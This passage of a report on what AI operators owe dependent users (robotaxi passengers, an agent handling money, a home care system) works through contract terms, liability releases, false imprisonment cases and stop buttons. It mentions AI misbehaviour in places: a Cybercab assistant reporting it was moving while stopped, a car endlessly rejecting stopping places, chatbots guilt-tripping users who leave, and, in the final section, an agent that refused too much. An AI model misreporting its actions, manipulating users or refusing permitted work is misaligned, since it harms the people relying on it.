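If the woman's agent had been covered by OpenAI's terms and she had paid $20 a month for a year, she could recover at most $240, however much she lost on the flat. OpenAI also requires users to check the system's output before they use it. Checking is a reasonable thing to ask for a draft letter, but it is much harder when an agent acts before its user has seen anything.

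Business customers have had more protection than consumers. In a 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promised to tell them if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and let them end the contract. In its consumer terms, OpenAI promises notice of higher subscription prices and harmful changes to the terms, but not of updates that make the assistant worse.

Arbitration has some advantages for users. A passenger who brings a claim against Waymo pays no more than $250 in filing fees, and either side can still use a small claims court. However, the arbitrator cannot combine different people's claims, so a hundred passengers stranded on the same evening would each have to bring a separate case. Waymo's arbitrations are also confidential, so future customers might never learn the results, which is a problem for a view that relies on customers to punish bad operators.

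### Competition first

Competition does not seem to have produced very different terms, so a customer who dislikes one company's terms may not find better ones at another. Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use*, which also cover robotaxis booked through its app, contain a warning about erratic driving that is almost identical to Waymo's. Uber sends injury and death claims to arbitration too, and denies that it is a common carrier. Under Motional's *Liability Waiver for Rides*, passengers must accept a limit on the company's liability in order to ride in its cars.

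Competition probably works better on fares and waiting times, which customers can see. *Regulating Robotaxis* starts with this kind of competition and would let any company that passes safety checks enter the market with as many vehicles as it likes. Riders could cancel a subscription at any time and get a refund for the unused part. They could also compare and book rival services in one place, and regulators might have to make dominant companies take part.

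Customers can cancel Waymo's Premier subscription at any time but get no refund for the rest of the month (Waymo, 2026). This is mild lock-in, though an annual subscription on the same terms would be more serious.

*Regulating Robotaxis* also argues that competition can improve safety. Engineers whose managers reject an idea can take it to another company, and two independently developed systems might eventually back each other up in the same car. If hackers forced one company to ground its fleet, another could pick up its riders.

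But according to the article, competition is unlikely to last, because a bigger fleet has lower costs and shorter waits. The article compares riders without cars to a farmer who depends on a single railway to get perishable crops to market. Once the crops are ready, the railway can charge the farmer nearly as much as they are worth. A dominant robotaxi company could similarly work out from a rider's habits that she has no car, and charge her more.

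The article would therefore forbid companies to set fares based on information about an individual rider. Companies would have to report every fare to a regulator, which could impose price controls if a monopolist raised fares for everybody. Regulators would also require the industry to keep enough vehicles for emergencies, because extra cars that mostly sit idle are unprofitable. Each company would provide a share of these vehicles, perhaps with a subsidy. It would also carry people out of an evacuation zone for free, and the government would cover the cost.

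These proposals are a concession that choice stops protecting people once they have nowhere else to go. The article applies this to people who have given up their cars, but it is equally true of a passenger during a ride. Even if ten robotaxi companies had served Wuhan, Lu would still have depended on the one whose car he was in. The prospect of losing his next fare might have encouraged Baidu to prepare better, but it could not have moved the car that evening. If riders' lack of alternatives justifies a rule on fares, it seems to justify a rule on rescue too.

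The man with the care system has a similar problem over a longer period. Rivals may offer new customers excellent terms while his own operator raises his price because it knows how hard it would be for him to switch.

### A release at the hospital door

The contract view relies on both agreed terms and ordinary liability, but an operator can write terms that remove its liability. In California, the main legal limit on such terms comes from a hospital case.

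Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA Medical Center, a charitable research hospital, in June 1956. He was in great pain and under sedation when he signed a form releasing the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, as long as it had chosen them carefully. He later sued over his treatment by two doctors, and his wife continued the case after he died. A jury found that he had known, or should have known, what the release meant.

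In *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California*, the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a patient's agreement not to hold a hospital liable for negligence. Justice Tobriner (1963) accepted that people may normally agree to take on a risk in return for something, but said Tunkl had not really done so voluntarily. The admission room "contains no bargaining table", he wrote, and Tunkl was in no position to negotiate or look for another hospital.

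The hospital argued that negligence claims would divert money from medical research, an argument much like the economic case against special duties. Tobriner replied that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would account for the experimental nature of the treatment. He also refused to give charity patients less protection than paying ones, which is relevant to free AI services.

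Tobriner listed six features of agreements in which courts had struck down such releases. A court can strike down a release even if the agreement has only some of these features, though the one in Tunkl had all six. The table applies them to the three recurring cases, assuming California law governs each and the operator has tried to exclude liability for negligence.

| Feature | Passenger | Woman with an agent | Man with a care system |
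|---|---|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Yes | Probably, when it handles money | Probably |
| The service is important, and a necessity for some people | Yes | Important, but seldom a necessity | Yes, for the alarm and reminders |
| The seller offers it to any qualifying member of the public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The seller has much greater bargaining power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
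| The contract is standard, and the buyer cannot pay more for protection | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| The buyer's person or property is under the seller's control | Her body | Her accounts, while the agent has access | His alarm and records, but not his body |

Passengers in driverless cars have the strongest case against being held to a release from liability. Waymo told California's regulator in January 2026 that it was providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week to paying members of the public. It has nearly complete control over these passengers, and its terms forbid them to touch the steering wheel or pedals. A court would probably refuse to enforce a release that covered injuring them through negligence.

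The woman with the agent could point to earlier Californian decisions, which Tobriner cites, that stopped banks and bailees from excluding liability for carelessness. She had entrusted her accounts to the operator, and stopping the agent would not undo what it had already done. But most people can still sell shares and cancel leases themselves, so her case could go either way.

For the man at home, much depends on whether a court considers the service essential. In *Whitehead v. City of Oakland* (2024), the California Court of Appeal enforced a release that a cyclist had signed before a charity training ride, because it considered the event recreational and nonessential. An operator could say the same of evening conversations with an AI companion, but not plausibly of an alarm that tells the man's daughter he may have fallen. After a fall, the operator may also control whether anyone comes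 to help.

### The limits of *Tunkl*

A court may uphold a release even when the operator controls the person harmed. After a disabled child drowned at a summer camp run by the City of Santa Barbara, a court applied Tobriner's six features and upheld the parents' release for ordinary negligence. In 2007 the California Supreme Court let that ruling stand but held that the release could not cover gross negligence. A child at camp seems about as fully in an operator's control as anyone could be, so if the carrier view is right, control should count for more morally than it did in this case.

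*Assumption of Risk in Consumer Contracts and the Distraction of Unconscionability* argues that courts have since moved away from Tobriner's question about the public interest and now typically ask whether a release is unconscionable. That standard requires a very high degree of unfairness, so companies usually win.

The California Supreme Court's more recent decision in *Whitehead v. City of Oakland* (2025) helps users in a different way. Ty Whitehead, the cyclist on the charity ride, had hit a deep pothole and suffered a brain injury. The court reversed the lower court and held that nobody can sign away in advance a claim for breach of a statutory duty that protects public safety. A plaintiff with such a claim does not need to rely on Tobriner's six features.

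This could matter a great deal to robotaxi passengers, because a California statute requires carriers to use utmost care. If a robotaxi company is a common carrier, a passenger could argue that no release can remove that duty. The argument is untested. In a separate opinion, which the law firm Horvitz & Levy quotes, Justice Kruger wrote that the rule does not defeat every release that touches on statutory law.

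### Agreeing beforehand and choosing during use

A passenger who books a driverless car knows she will not be able to steer it. She can sensibly agree to that, and to a disclosed risk of delay, in return for a cheaper or more convenient ride. But she agrees while she can still take a bus. Once the car has stopped on an expressway, she may want to get out, speak to somebody or have the car moved, and the operator cannot tell which from her earlier agreement.

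Companies often write terms of service that treat continued use as agreement to new terms. Waymo and Uber both do this, and OpenAI tells users who object to a change to stop using the service. That is fair to someone who uses a chatbot now and then, but not to someone who relies on an AI system for medicine reminders.

Some dependent users never agreed to any terms. Waymo makes the account holder responsible for making sure that guests accept its terms, but a sleeping child in the back seat cannot accept them. A patient whose hospital chose the software has not agreed to its terms either.

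A defender of the contract view can rightly reply that advance consent sometimes has to bind people later. A patient under anaesthetic cannot renegotiate her operation, and a passenger should not be able to make a car stop in a tunnel because she has changed her mind. But the patient's consent to surgery does not extend to careless surgery.

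## The control view: users must be able to stop the system or leave it

Some philosophers hold that having to depend on someone else's goodwill is a wrong in itself. On this control view, users need the power to stop the system or leave it. An operator might drive its passengers carefully, guard its users' files, serve them loyally and keep its contracts, but without that power they must still rely on it to go on behaving well.

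### The kind master

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) starts from the Roman idea that a slave is the clearest example of an unfree person, however much latitude the master allows. A slave with an indulgent master might go years without receiving an order, but he could do as he liked only because the master let him.

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University, calls this condition domination. One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates someone if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. For example, Pettit says a worker has latitude but not liberty if her employer could fire her for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time.

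Having options is therefore not enough for freedom. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's remark that there must also be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" and lose little or nothing by doing so. For the man who lives alone with a care system, the operator is such a doorkeeper. It may treat him well, but it can raise his price, change his companion's personality or close his account. He may put off complaining about a missed reminder because he doesn't want to annoy the operator, even though nobody has threatened him.

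Pettit does not think every power of this kind makes a person unfree. The serious cases concern basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house and associating with others. An operator that controls only the music in a car has little power over the passenger. An operator has much more power if it controls whether the passenger can get out, or, in another case, whether a woman can use her savings.

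Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, which means ranking below another person. On his account, only individual people can subordinate one another, and at least one of them must be aware of the difference in power. This excludes most users of a company's software. Pettit's account includes them, because a company can dominate people without their knowing. For Pettit, a person is unfree while another party has power over her basic liberties, even if she learns of it only later. A user might learn, for example, that the operator could always have locked her accounts.

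### Software without a will

Many writers in Pettit's tradition hold that only agents can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that agents here are beings that can act intentionally on their beliefs and desires. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue that automated government could even reduce domination. They say an algorithm has no will of its own and takes decisions away from officials who may be tired, hungry or proud. But they accept that a bank's customers must be able to challenge its lending algorithm, which might otherwise "simply transmit the will of its creators".

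An operator has a will, whether or not software can have one, and it can usually change the software or switch it off. The control view is therefore mainly a complaint about operators. It fits pure malfunctions such as the Wuhan stoppage less well, because Baidu presumably wanted the cars to move as much as the passengers did.

### Whether enforceable duties are enough

An operator does not have power to interfere at will if a court will punish it for doing so. Pettit relies heavily on law, which can protect people's choices and give them recourse against anyone who interferes. He considers people adequately protected if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if they are not completely insulated from other people's power. Social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may sometimes be enough to restrain a powerful person.

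An airline passenger can neither stop the plane nor leave it, yet few people would say the pilot dominates her. A pilot who flew to another city on a whim would lose his licence and perhaps go to prison. If the duties of carriers and fiduciaries restrained AI operators as firmly, their users would not need a control for every danger. This is a good answer to the view that users are free only if they have such controls.

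But the answer depends on users being able to enforce those duties. A passenger stuck for an hour has little reason to sue for the price of her fare, especially if the operator holds the evidence, and the operator knows this. Legal duties probably protect people better against large, obvious injuries than against small wrongs that are not worth suing over. Being able to leave may protect users from those small wrongs more than being able to sue.

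A control is also insecure if the user has no legal right to it. An operator that can update its software overnight can remove a stop button as easily as it added one, so the user has the button only as long as the operator allows it. Dependent users therefore need laws that prevent the operator from withdrawing their controls whenever it likes.

### No boat to the shore

Three old cases on false imprisonment, the civil wrong of confining someone without lawful authority, show how judges have treated people who wanted to leave.

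Florence Whittaker had left a religious movement led by Frank Sanford and planned to travel from Jaffa to America by steamer. Sanford persuaded her to sail on his yacht instead, repeatedly assuring her that he would not detain her on board once they reached port. The yacht arrived in Maine in May 1910, but for nearly four weeks she could not get a boat to leave in, until a sheriff took her off under a court order. *Whittaker v. Sanford* upheld the jury's finding of false imprisonment. "The boat is the key," wrote Justice Savage (1912), because Sanford had confined her by refusing to let her use one.

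Whittaker had gone ashore several times with her husband to shop, visit a bank and have a family picnic. The court cut her damages from $1,100 to $500 partly because of these trips, but did not accept that she had been free. By the same reasoning, a user who can take an afternoon's break from an AI system may still not be free to leave it.

There was evidence that Sanford told Whittaker she could have a boat whenever she wished, but refused each time she asked to use one right then. He also said he would leave the decision to her husband, who said he would have to see Sanford about it. The court held that referring her to her husband was not enough, because Sanford controlled the boats. Companies that share control of a robotaxi should likewise not be able to send a passenger back and forth between them.

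On one point, though, *Whittaker* goes against Pettit. Savage wrote that if Sanford had not used his power to keep Whittaker aboard, "the possession of the power cannot count against the defendant". Pettit would object to Sanford having that power even if he never used it. The case supports a right to leave but not the whole control view.

### A penny to leave the wharf

In Sydney in June 1905, a man named Robertson paid a penny to enter a ferry company's wharf, found he had missed his boat, and decided to go back to the street. The company charged everyone a penny to leave by the turnstile, whether or not they had travelled, and he refused to pay again. Its staff held him back by force for about 20 minutes, until he squeezed through a gap beside the turnstile.

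A jury awarded Robertson £100, but the High Court of Australia set the verdict aside in *The Balmain New Ferry Company Limited v. Robertson* (1906). The judges held that he had agreed to the terms of leaving, because he had used the wharf before and knew how the turnstiles worked. He could also have left by water. The Privy Council dismissed his appeal in 1909, in a decision usually known as *Robinson v. Balmain New Ferry* (1910). A summary of that decision, *Robertson v The Balmain New Ferry Company Ltd*, gives the same two reasons.

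Robertson argued that the water around the wharf was as much a barrier as a wall. Water was a barrier for Whittaker because she had nobody to row her ashore, but the ferry company was ready to carry Robertson across on its next boat. The two decisions are consistent if confinement depends on whether someone will provide a usable way out.

Justice O'Connor compared Robertson to a railway passenger who changes her mind during the journey. The passenger cannot insist that the train make an unscheduled stop, because she has agreed to travel by its timetable. O'Connor accepted that a creditor may not detain a debtor to make him pay, but thought Robertson's agreement about the turnstile made his case different.

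That distinction seems morally weak. The railway keeps the passenger aboard because stopping would disrupt everyone else's journey. The ferry company could have opened its turnstile at once, but kept Robertson there mainly to protect its system of collecting pennies. A robotaxi operator may fairly make a passenger wait until the car reaches a safe place to stop, but it should not keep her locked in until she pays a disputed fare, even if its terms allow it.

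### A miner at the bottom of the shaft

On 30 May 1911, a miner named Herd and two others at Thornley Colliery in north-east England refused to do work they believed was unsafe. At about 11 a.m. they asked to return to the surface. The lift was the only way out, and the overman had orders not to let them leave. The Colliery Guardian's *Miner's Claim for False Imprisonment* (1914) reports that Herd claimed he had been confined until 1.30 p.m., although the Lord Chancellor attributed only about 20 minutes at the bottom of the shaft to the refusal to let him up.

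The House of Lords ruled against Herd without asking the company's lawyers to speak. Under the terms on which he had entered the mine, he was entitled to use the cage only at the end of his shift. A statute required mines to keep lifting apparatus constantly available, but it did not let a miner use the cage whenever he pleased. The Lord Chancellor was willing to accept that the company had refused Herd the cage as punishment for breaking his contract, but thought this made no difference. *Herd v Weardale Steel Coal and Coke Co Ltd*, a summary of the ruling, explains that the contract ruled out a claim of false imprisonment.

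*Herd* is the hardest of these decisions to defend morally. A miner who goes underground can be taken to accept that he must wait while the cage is lifting coal. It is much less plausible that he also agrees to be kept there as a punishment, particularly for refusing work he thinks might kill him. The company did not need to hold him, since it could sue him for breach of contract, which it did, recovering five shillings.

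Herd at least knew when his shift would end, and Robertson knew that another ferry would come. People can sensibly agree to be confined for a time if they know roughly how long it will last and why it is necessary. A passenger in a car stalled on an expressway knows neither. Her agreement to be driven across the city should cover the time needed to stop safely, but not an indefinite wait or confinement that serves only to pressure her.

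A user can also ask someone to restrain her. Hamilton mentions Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking up the drink. A user might tell her agent to ignore any instruction she gives after midnight to sell shares. If it refuses her at one in the morning, the operator is carrying out her wishes, provided she can change the setting the next day.

### Clarkson's ride in a Cybercab

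In his *Sunday Times* column in November 2026, the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson described two attempts to ride in Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Potter summarises the column in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*. The first car stopped round the corner from the pickup point while its onboard assistant reported that it was moving. Clarkson said the second ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that were not there, and that he was worried for about ten minutes.

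One passenger reported that the car drove past his destination. It told him it was searching for a safe place to pull over, then passed several places he thought were perfectly good. His account does not show how often this happens, but it describes two different failures of control.

While the car was running red lights, Clarkson needed a way to make it stop driving. At the destination, the software was trying to end the ride but rejected places where Clarkson thought the car could stop. He might have missed a fire hydrant, or the software might have been far too cautious. The fault was that nothing limited how long the software could keep looking. A sensible rule would give the car perhaps two minutes, after which a person working for the operator would have to speak to the passenger and choose a place.

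### Stopping at once, stopping safely and reaching a person

An immediate override takes effect regardless of what the system calculates. It is useful when the system's judgment has failed, but it can leave a car stopped in a fast lane or a bank transfer half done. A request to stop safely lets the user decide that the activity will end and leaves the system to work out how. This avoids many bad stops, although a system with faulty judgment may still choose a bad point to stop. An appeal asks a person with authority to review and change what the system has done, which is slower and only works if someone responds.

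The woman whose agent is moving her money needs to be able to override new payments immediately, since a short delay in paying a bill rarely hurts anyone else. If a transfer is already under way, she needs to be able to stop it safely and have a clear record of it. The man with the care system should be able to end a conversation at once, but the system could reasonably ask him to confirm before it switches off the alarm to his daughter. The passengers stranded in Wuhan needed to reach a person.

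### When a stop button does more harm than good

In an invented example, a robotaxi fleet makes 10 million trips a year, and its operator can install either a button that stops the car at once or one that signals it to pull over safely. The cars make a dangerous driving error on 100 trips a year, and each error causes an expected $50,000 of harm unless the passenger prevents it. On another 5,000 trips, passengers press the button by accident or because something harmless alarms them.

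| | Stop at once | Pull over safely |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that passengers prevent | 60 | 30 |
| Harm prevented | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Mistaken presses | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected harm from each mistaken press | $1,000 | $40 |
| Harm caused | $5,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Net effect | $2,000,000 worse | $1,300,000 better |

The safer button prevents fewer errors than the immediate one, because it is slower and depends on the software that has gone wrong. It still does better overall, because one correct use of the immediate button makes up for only 50 mistaken ones, and this fleet has about 83 mistaken presses for every correct one.

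If the software improves and makes only ten dangerous errors a year, but passengers are as nervous as before, the immediate button prevents $300,000 of harm and still causes $5 million. Even the safer button then causes more harm than it prevents, $200,000 against $150,000. If a person answered every press and talked passengers out of nine in ten mistaken presses, the harm from mistakes would fall to $20,000. About 5,000 calls at $10 each would cost another $50,000, so the safer button would have a net benefit of $80,000, as long as the calls did not delay the correct presses.

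The safety argument for user control therefore weakens as AI systems become more reliable, but Pettit's does not, because a very safe operator may still have power over whether a passenger can leave. If no one answers the calls, the safer button in the improved fleet costs $50,000 a year more than it saves. That is half a cent a trip, which seems a fair price for being able to end a journey.

The immediate stop button would be harder to justify on the same ground. Many of the people hurt by a sudden stop would be in the cars behind, and they have not agreed to take that risk for the sake of a passenger's freedom. A user has a much stronger claim to an immediate override when a mistake would mainly hurt her, as when she cancels her own agent's purchases.

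### Widen's warning about liability

Giving passengers a control could also expose them to blame. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argues that a button to end a ride early may give a passenger enough control to count legally as the car's operator or driver. Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks* says this could matter most to someone who takes a robotaxi because she is drunk. If the car killed somebody, a prosecutor might ask whether she had been driving it.

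Waymo replied that passengers would not take on responsibility for injuries or damage caused by its vehicles. The company can decide not to blame its passengers, but that decision would not bind a prosecutor. State laws vary, and Widen thinks a person needs surprisingly little control to count as a driver under them. In California, if nobody is in the driver's seat, the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle is whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A passenger who starts a trip might fit that wording even if the car had no stop button, so removing the button would not clearly protect her.

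Widen and Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, want legislators to place liability on the companies, unless the passenger was reckless or negligent. That is better than giving the passenger no way to stop the car. Passengers press a stop button because they are frightened or want to get out, often with little idea of what the car is about to do. A legislature could protect a passenger who asks the car to stop in good faith, and still punish one who does it to cause a crash.

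### People who never chose the system

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013, partly to detect fraud. When records did not match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire and could find her guilty of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The agency demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the sum, and took money from wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automatic findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong.

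These claimants had no other unemployment agency to use. They could avoid the system only by giving up benefits, and some discovered the accusation after they had stopped claiming. The reasoning in *Balmain* and *Herd* does not apply to them, because both decisions relied on a man's choice to enter a place whose rules he knew. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants, some of whom had by then waited years, to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights.

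Innocent claimants needed an appeal to a person who could look at the evidence and cancel the finding. A stop button would not solve the problem, because guilty claimants would use it too. The appeal also had to come before the agency took their money, since a refund two years later is of limited help to someone who cannot pay her rent this month.

European law already gives people a right of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an institution may claim that an employee made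 the decision when he merely approved the software's recommendation. The EU's highest court narrowed that gap in 2023 by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further on override, but gives the power to the system's overseers, not to patients or claimants. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can disregard or reverse the output, or halt the system in a safe state. These overseers will usually work for the organisation using the system. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

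Colorado's 2024 AI law included a right to appeal important adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed the law and then replaced it in 2026. People who cannot leave a system have reason to worry when legislators can still revise their protection before it takes effect.

The control view's strongest claim about imposed systems is that users should have a right to appeal to a human. The person who hears the appeal must have time to examine the outcome and the power to change it. An appeal gives the user no control if that person must accept whatever score the software produces.

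### China's rule on leaving an AI companion

China's rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, and they directly address how users leave. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must offer a convenient way out, such as an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, providers must stop promptly and may not obstruct her by continuing the conversation.

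China's rule goes beyond the law of false imprisonment. In *Whittaker*, the trial judge told the jury that the restraint had to be physical and that moral influence alone was not enough. A companion that begs its user to stay does not physically restrain her, but China's rule still forbids it to delay her exit. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan mentions studies in which chatbots tried to make departing users feel guilty.

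The measures also require providers to let users copy and delete their chat histories, which makes it easier to move to another service. They do not cover work assistants or customer service software that offers no continuing emotional interaction, so they would probably not help the woman with an agent in her accounts. They might help the man with the care system, at least with his evening conversations.

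The fines are modest. Where no other law sets a punishment, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to twice that if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The authorities can also order the provider to stop offering the service. This is a far more serious threat to the company, but it would cut off the users who depend on the service.

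Xin thinks it is still hard to balance users' autonomy against the protection they may need. The exit rule solves only part of that problem for the man living alone. He can end a conversation with one word, but he still needs something to remind him to take his medicines the next morning.

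## When an operator may refuse a dependent user

An operator can turn someone away before she starts using a system, refuse an instruction while she is using it, or expel her. If a robotaxi company turns a customer away at the kerb, she can usually take a bus, but a passenger can't do that if the company doesn't let her out when she asks, or leaves her on an expressway because her payment failed.

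### Why a late refusal needs a better reason

By the time the car is moving, the passenger has given up her other ways of travelling because the operator accepted her. A refusal at the kerb leaves her roughly where she was, but a refusal on the expressway can leave her worse off than if the company had never offered the ride, so the operator needs a stronger reason to refuse her mid-journey. Expelling her usually needs the strongest reason, because when the operator refuses only an instruction, it is still looking after her.

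A user who depends on an AI system is not entitled to have it obey every instruction. A passenger with no other way home still cannot order a self-driving car through a red light, because her dependence does not reduce the danger to other people. She can object, however, to a refusal that merely suits the operator, or to caution that greatly burdens her but not the operator.

Suppose a woman is moving flats and her landlord asks for a $2,000 deposit, slightly more than she told her AI agent to expect. There is a 90 per cent chance that she would want it paid. If she would not, paying wastes the $2,000, so the expected loss from paying is $200. If the agent refuses while she is at her desk, she can pay the deposit herself with about $10 worth of trouble, so the expected cost of refusing is about $9. If she is on a plane and the deposit is due before she lands, refusing could lose her the flat,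 at a cost of $5,000, which raises the expected cost to $4,500.

On these figures, the agent should leave the payment to her when she is at her desk and make it when she is on a flight. Paying would have the better average result even if there were only a 30 per cent chance that she wanted it. That chance is surely too low to justify paying, since people have a claim not to have their money spent against their wishes, whatever the average result. The operator can avoid most of these guesses by having the agent ask her at the outset what to do if it cannot reach her.

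A stricter rule on late refusals may lead operators to stop accepting people who seem likely to cause trouble, such as people with dementia who live alone, because those users would be hard to drop later. Protecting people during use therefore also requires some limit on whom operators may turn away at the start.

### The duty to serve

English courts long ago stopped some businesses from choosing their customers. *Cases on Public Service Companies* (Wyman, 1920) includes a 1683 case in which a carrier between London and Lymington refused a pack, although he had room for it and the customer offered to pay. The customer won, and the chief justice compared the carrier to an innkeeper who refuses a guest or a smith who refuses to shoe a horse.

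Chief Justice Holt gave a reason for this duty in his dissent in *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), where he argued that the postmaster-general was liable for a packet lost in the post. In a passage that Wyman quotes, Holt said that someone who takes up a trade for the public good has "vested an interest of himself in all the king's subjects" who will employ him. By that reasoning, a company that offers rides to everybody has given up the right to choose its passengers.

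Monopoly is another explanation, but it does not account for every duty to serve. In 1810, importers who wanted to store wine in London before paying import duty had to use the London Dock Company's warehouses, and the judges held that the company must store the wine for a reasonable fee. Bogen (1996), in *The Innkeeper's Tale*, points out that the public's right to a room at an inn was firmly established by the early seventeenth century, when judges were debating whether there were too many inns.

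Holt's reason protects a customer at the kerb, even where several companies compete for her. The argument from monopoly becomes stronger once she is inside the car, because only one company can then move it. In the warehouse case, Lord Ellenborough said that whoever takes the benefit of a monopoly must perform the duty attached to it "on reasonable terms". That case concerned wine, but the moral point applies at least as well to a passenger.

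The duty has always had exceptions. In *Bennett v. Dutton* (1839), the Superior Court of New Hampshire required a carrier to take goods only if he had room, he usually carried goods of that sort, and they arrived at a reasonable time and in suitable condition. Innkeepers could turn away people who were drunk, disorderly or contagious, according to the treatise chapter *Chapter XXX Innkeepers*. In an 1872 case described in EBSCO's *Common carriers*, the Supreme Court accepted that a carrier could refuse dangerous cargo.

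Most of these exceptions carry over easily to AI. A robotaxi company may decline a trip outside its service area, and an agent built to book travel may decline to trade shares. Courts do not appear to have extended the duty to serve to agents and care systems, so in those cases the duty is a moral proposal.

A reason that justifies refusing someone service may not justify ending service she already relies on. An innkeeper may turn away a drunk traveller at noon, but putting a drunk guest out in the snow at midnight is much harder to justify. The Californian judge who treated Uber as a common carrier took a similar view, holding that its duty to a passenger lasted until the passenger reached a relatively safe place.

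An operator with good reason to expel a user can often withdraw only the part of the service that causes the problem. If the man with the care system used his evening conversations to write threats to a neighbour, the operator could end the conversations, but it should keep the alarm and the medicine reminders running until someone else can take over.

### What the airline knew

US law expressly allows American airlines to refuse any passenger they decide "is, or might be, inimical to safety" (49 U.S.C. 44902). The best-known test for such refusals comes from *Williams v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), in which the Second Circuit applied an earlier version of the statute.

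Robert Williams, a Black American who had protested against racial discrimination, fled the United States in 1961 after learning that he had been indicted for kidnapping. In September 1969 he was flying home from Tanzania to surrender, with a TWA ticket from London to Detroit. The FBI had warned TWA that he was a fugitive, and its wanted bulletin described him as schizophrenic and extremely dangerous. TWA had suffered five hijackings that year, and its president refused to carry him. British officials searched Williams in London and found no weapons. But he had no visa, so they held him in Pentonville prison for a week, until TWA flew him and his lawyer to Detroit on a special flight.

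Williams sued and lost. The court asked whether TWA's opinion was reasonable given only the facts it knew when it decided. Airlines often have only minutes before take-off, so the judges did not expect TWA to investigate the FBI's claims, which Williams blamed on false accusations by racist whites. They also did not think the searches should have changed TWA's mind, since a hijacker can pretend to have a weapon.

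It is fair to judge a refusal without hindsight, and AI operators should be judged the same way. An agent that holds back a payment that looks like fraud has not wronged its user merely because the payment turns out to be genuine. But the court's argument from haste fits the facts badly. The FBI called TWA on 28 August, TWA's president made his decision on 4 September, and the flight left on the 6th. An operator that has nine days, or years of a user's records, should have to make some use of them. It should also reconsider when new evidence arrives, especially if the person it refused is stuck in the middle of a journey.

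Courts disagree about how strict the test is. In *Cordero v. Cia Mexicana De Aviacion Sa*, the Ninth Circuit held that an airline is not immune if its decision was "unreasonably or irrationally formed". The First Circuit, which condemns only arbitrary or capricious decisions, overturned a jury's verdict for a passenger whom American Airlines had declined to rebook. *Standard of Care When Airlines Remove or Refuse to Board Passengers*, an article from the law firm Kreindler, explains that both courts relied on *Williams*. Reasonableness seems the better standard for dependent users, who lose more from a careless refusal.

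Some reasons do not justify refusal unless safety is at stake. A federal rule in eCFR's *May carriers refuse to provide transportation on the basis of disability?* forbids airlines to refuse passengers because their disability causes involuntary behaviour that may offend or annoy others. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance for Airline Personnel on Non-discrimination in Air Travel* (2025) tells staff to consider all the circumstances and ask whether a passenger's appearance is the real cause of their concern. AI operators should be held to a similar standard. A man with dementia who swears at his care system every evening should not lose it because a filter has classed him as abusive.

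### What users keep under the developers' rules

The companies that build the leading AI models have published their own rules on refusals. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. The constitution uses the word "operator" only for a business or person that builds a product on Claude. Anthropic hosts the model and can change it, so it is an operator in the wider sense used in this report, though not as the constitution defines the word.

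A business that builds on Claude may limit what Claude does for users but may not use it against them. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it does not say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks.

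OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks the company's most basic rules above a business's instructions, and a business's instructions above the user's. The basic rules include trying to prevent imminent harm, for example by urging someone in danger to contact emergency services. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should also be clear about what it cannot provide when it declines part of a request.

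When a system refuses a dependent user, it should either connect them with a person who can act or arrange a safe alternative itself. Telling them to look elsewhere doesn't help the woman on the plane, or a man who has fallen and can reach only his care system, because they have nowhere else to look.

These rules govern how a model behaves in a conversation, not whether a company may close someone's account. Nor are they contractual promises to users. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026 and found none in which the company expressly accepted duties such as loyalty and obedience.

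### An agent that refused too much

Greenwood proposes that companies offering AI agents put such duties into their contracts. For the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, he tested whether OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini would follow them. He gave the model a list of duties and a set of authorisations, including a limit of $200 per purchase and a list of approved sellers. The model then answered 40 consumer requests and seven business ones.

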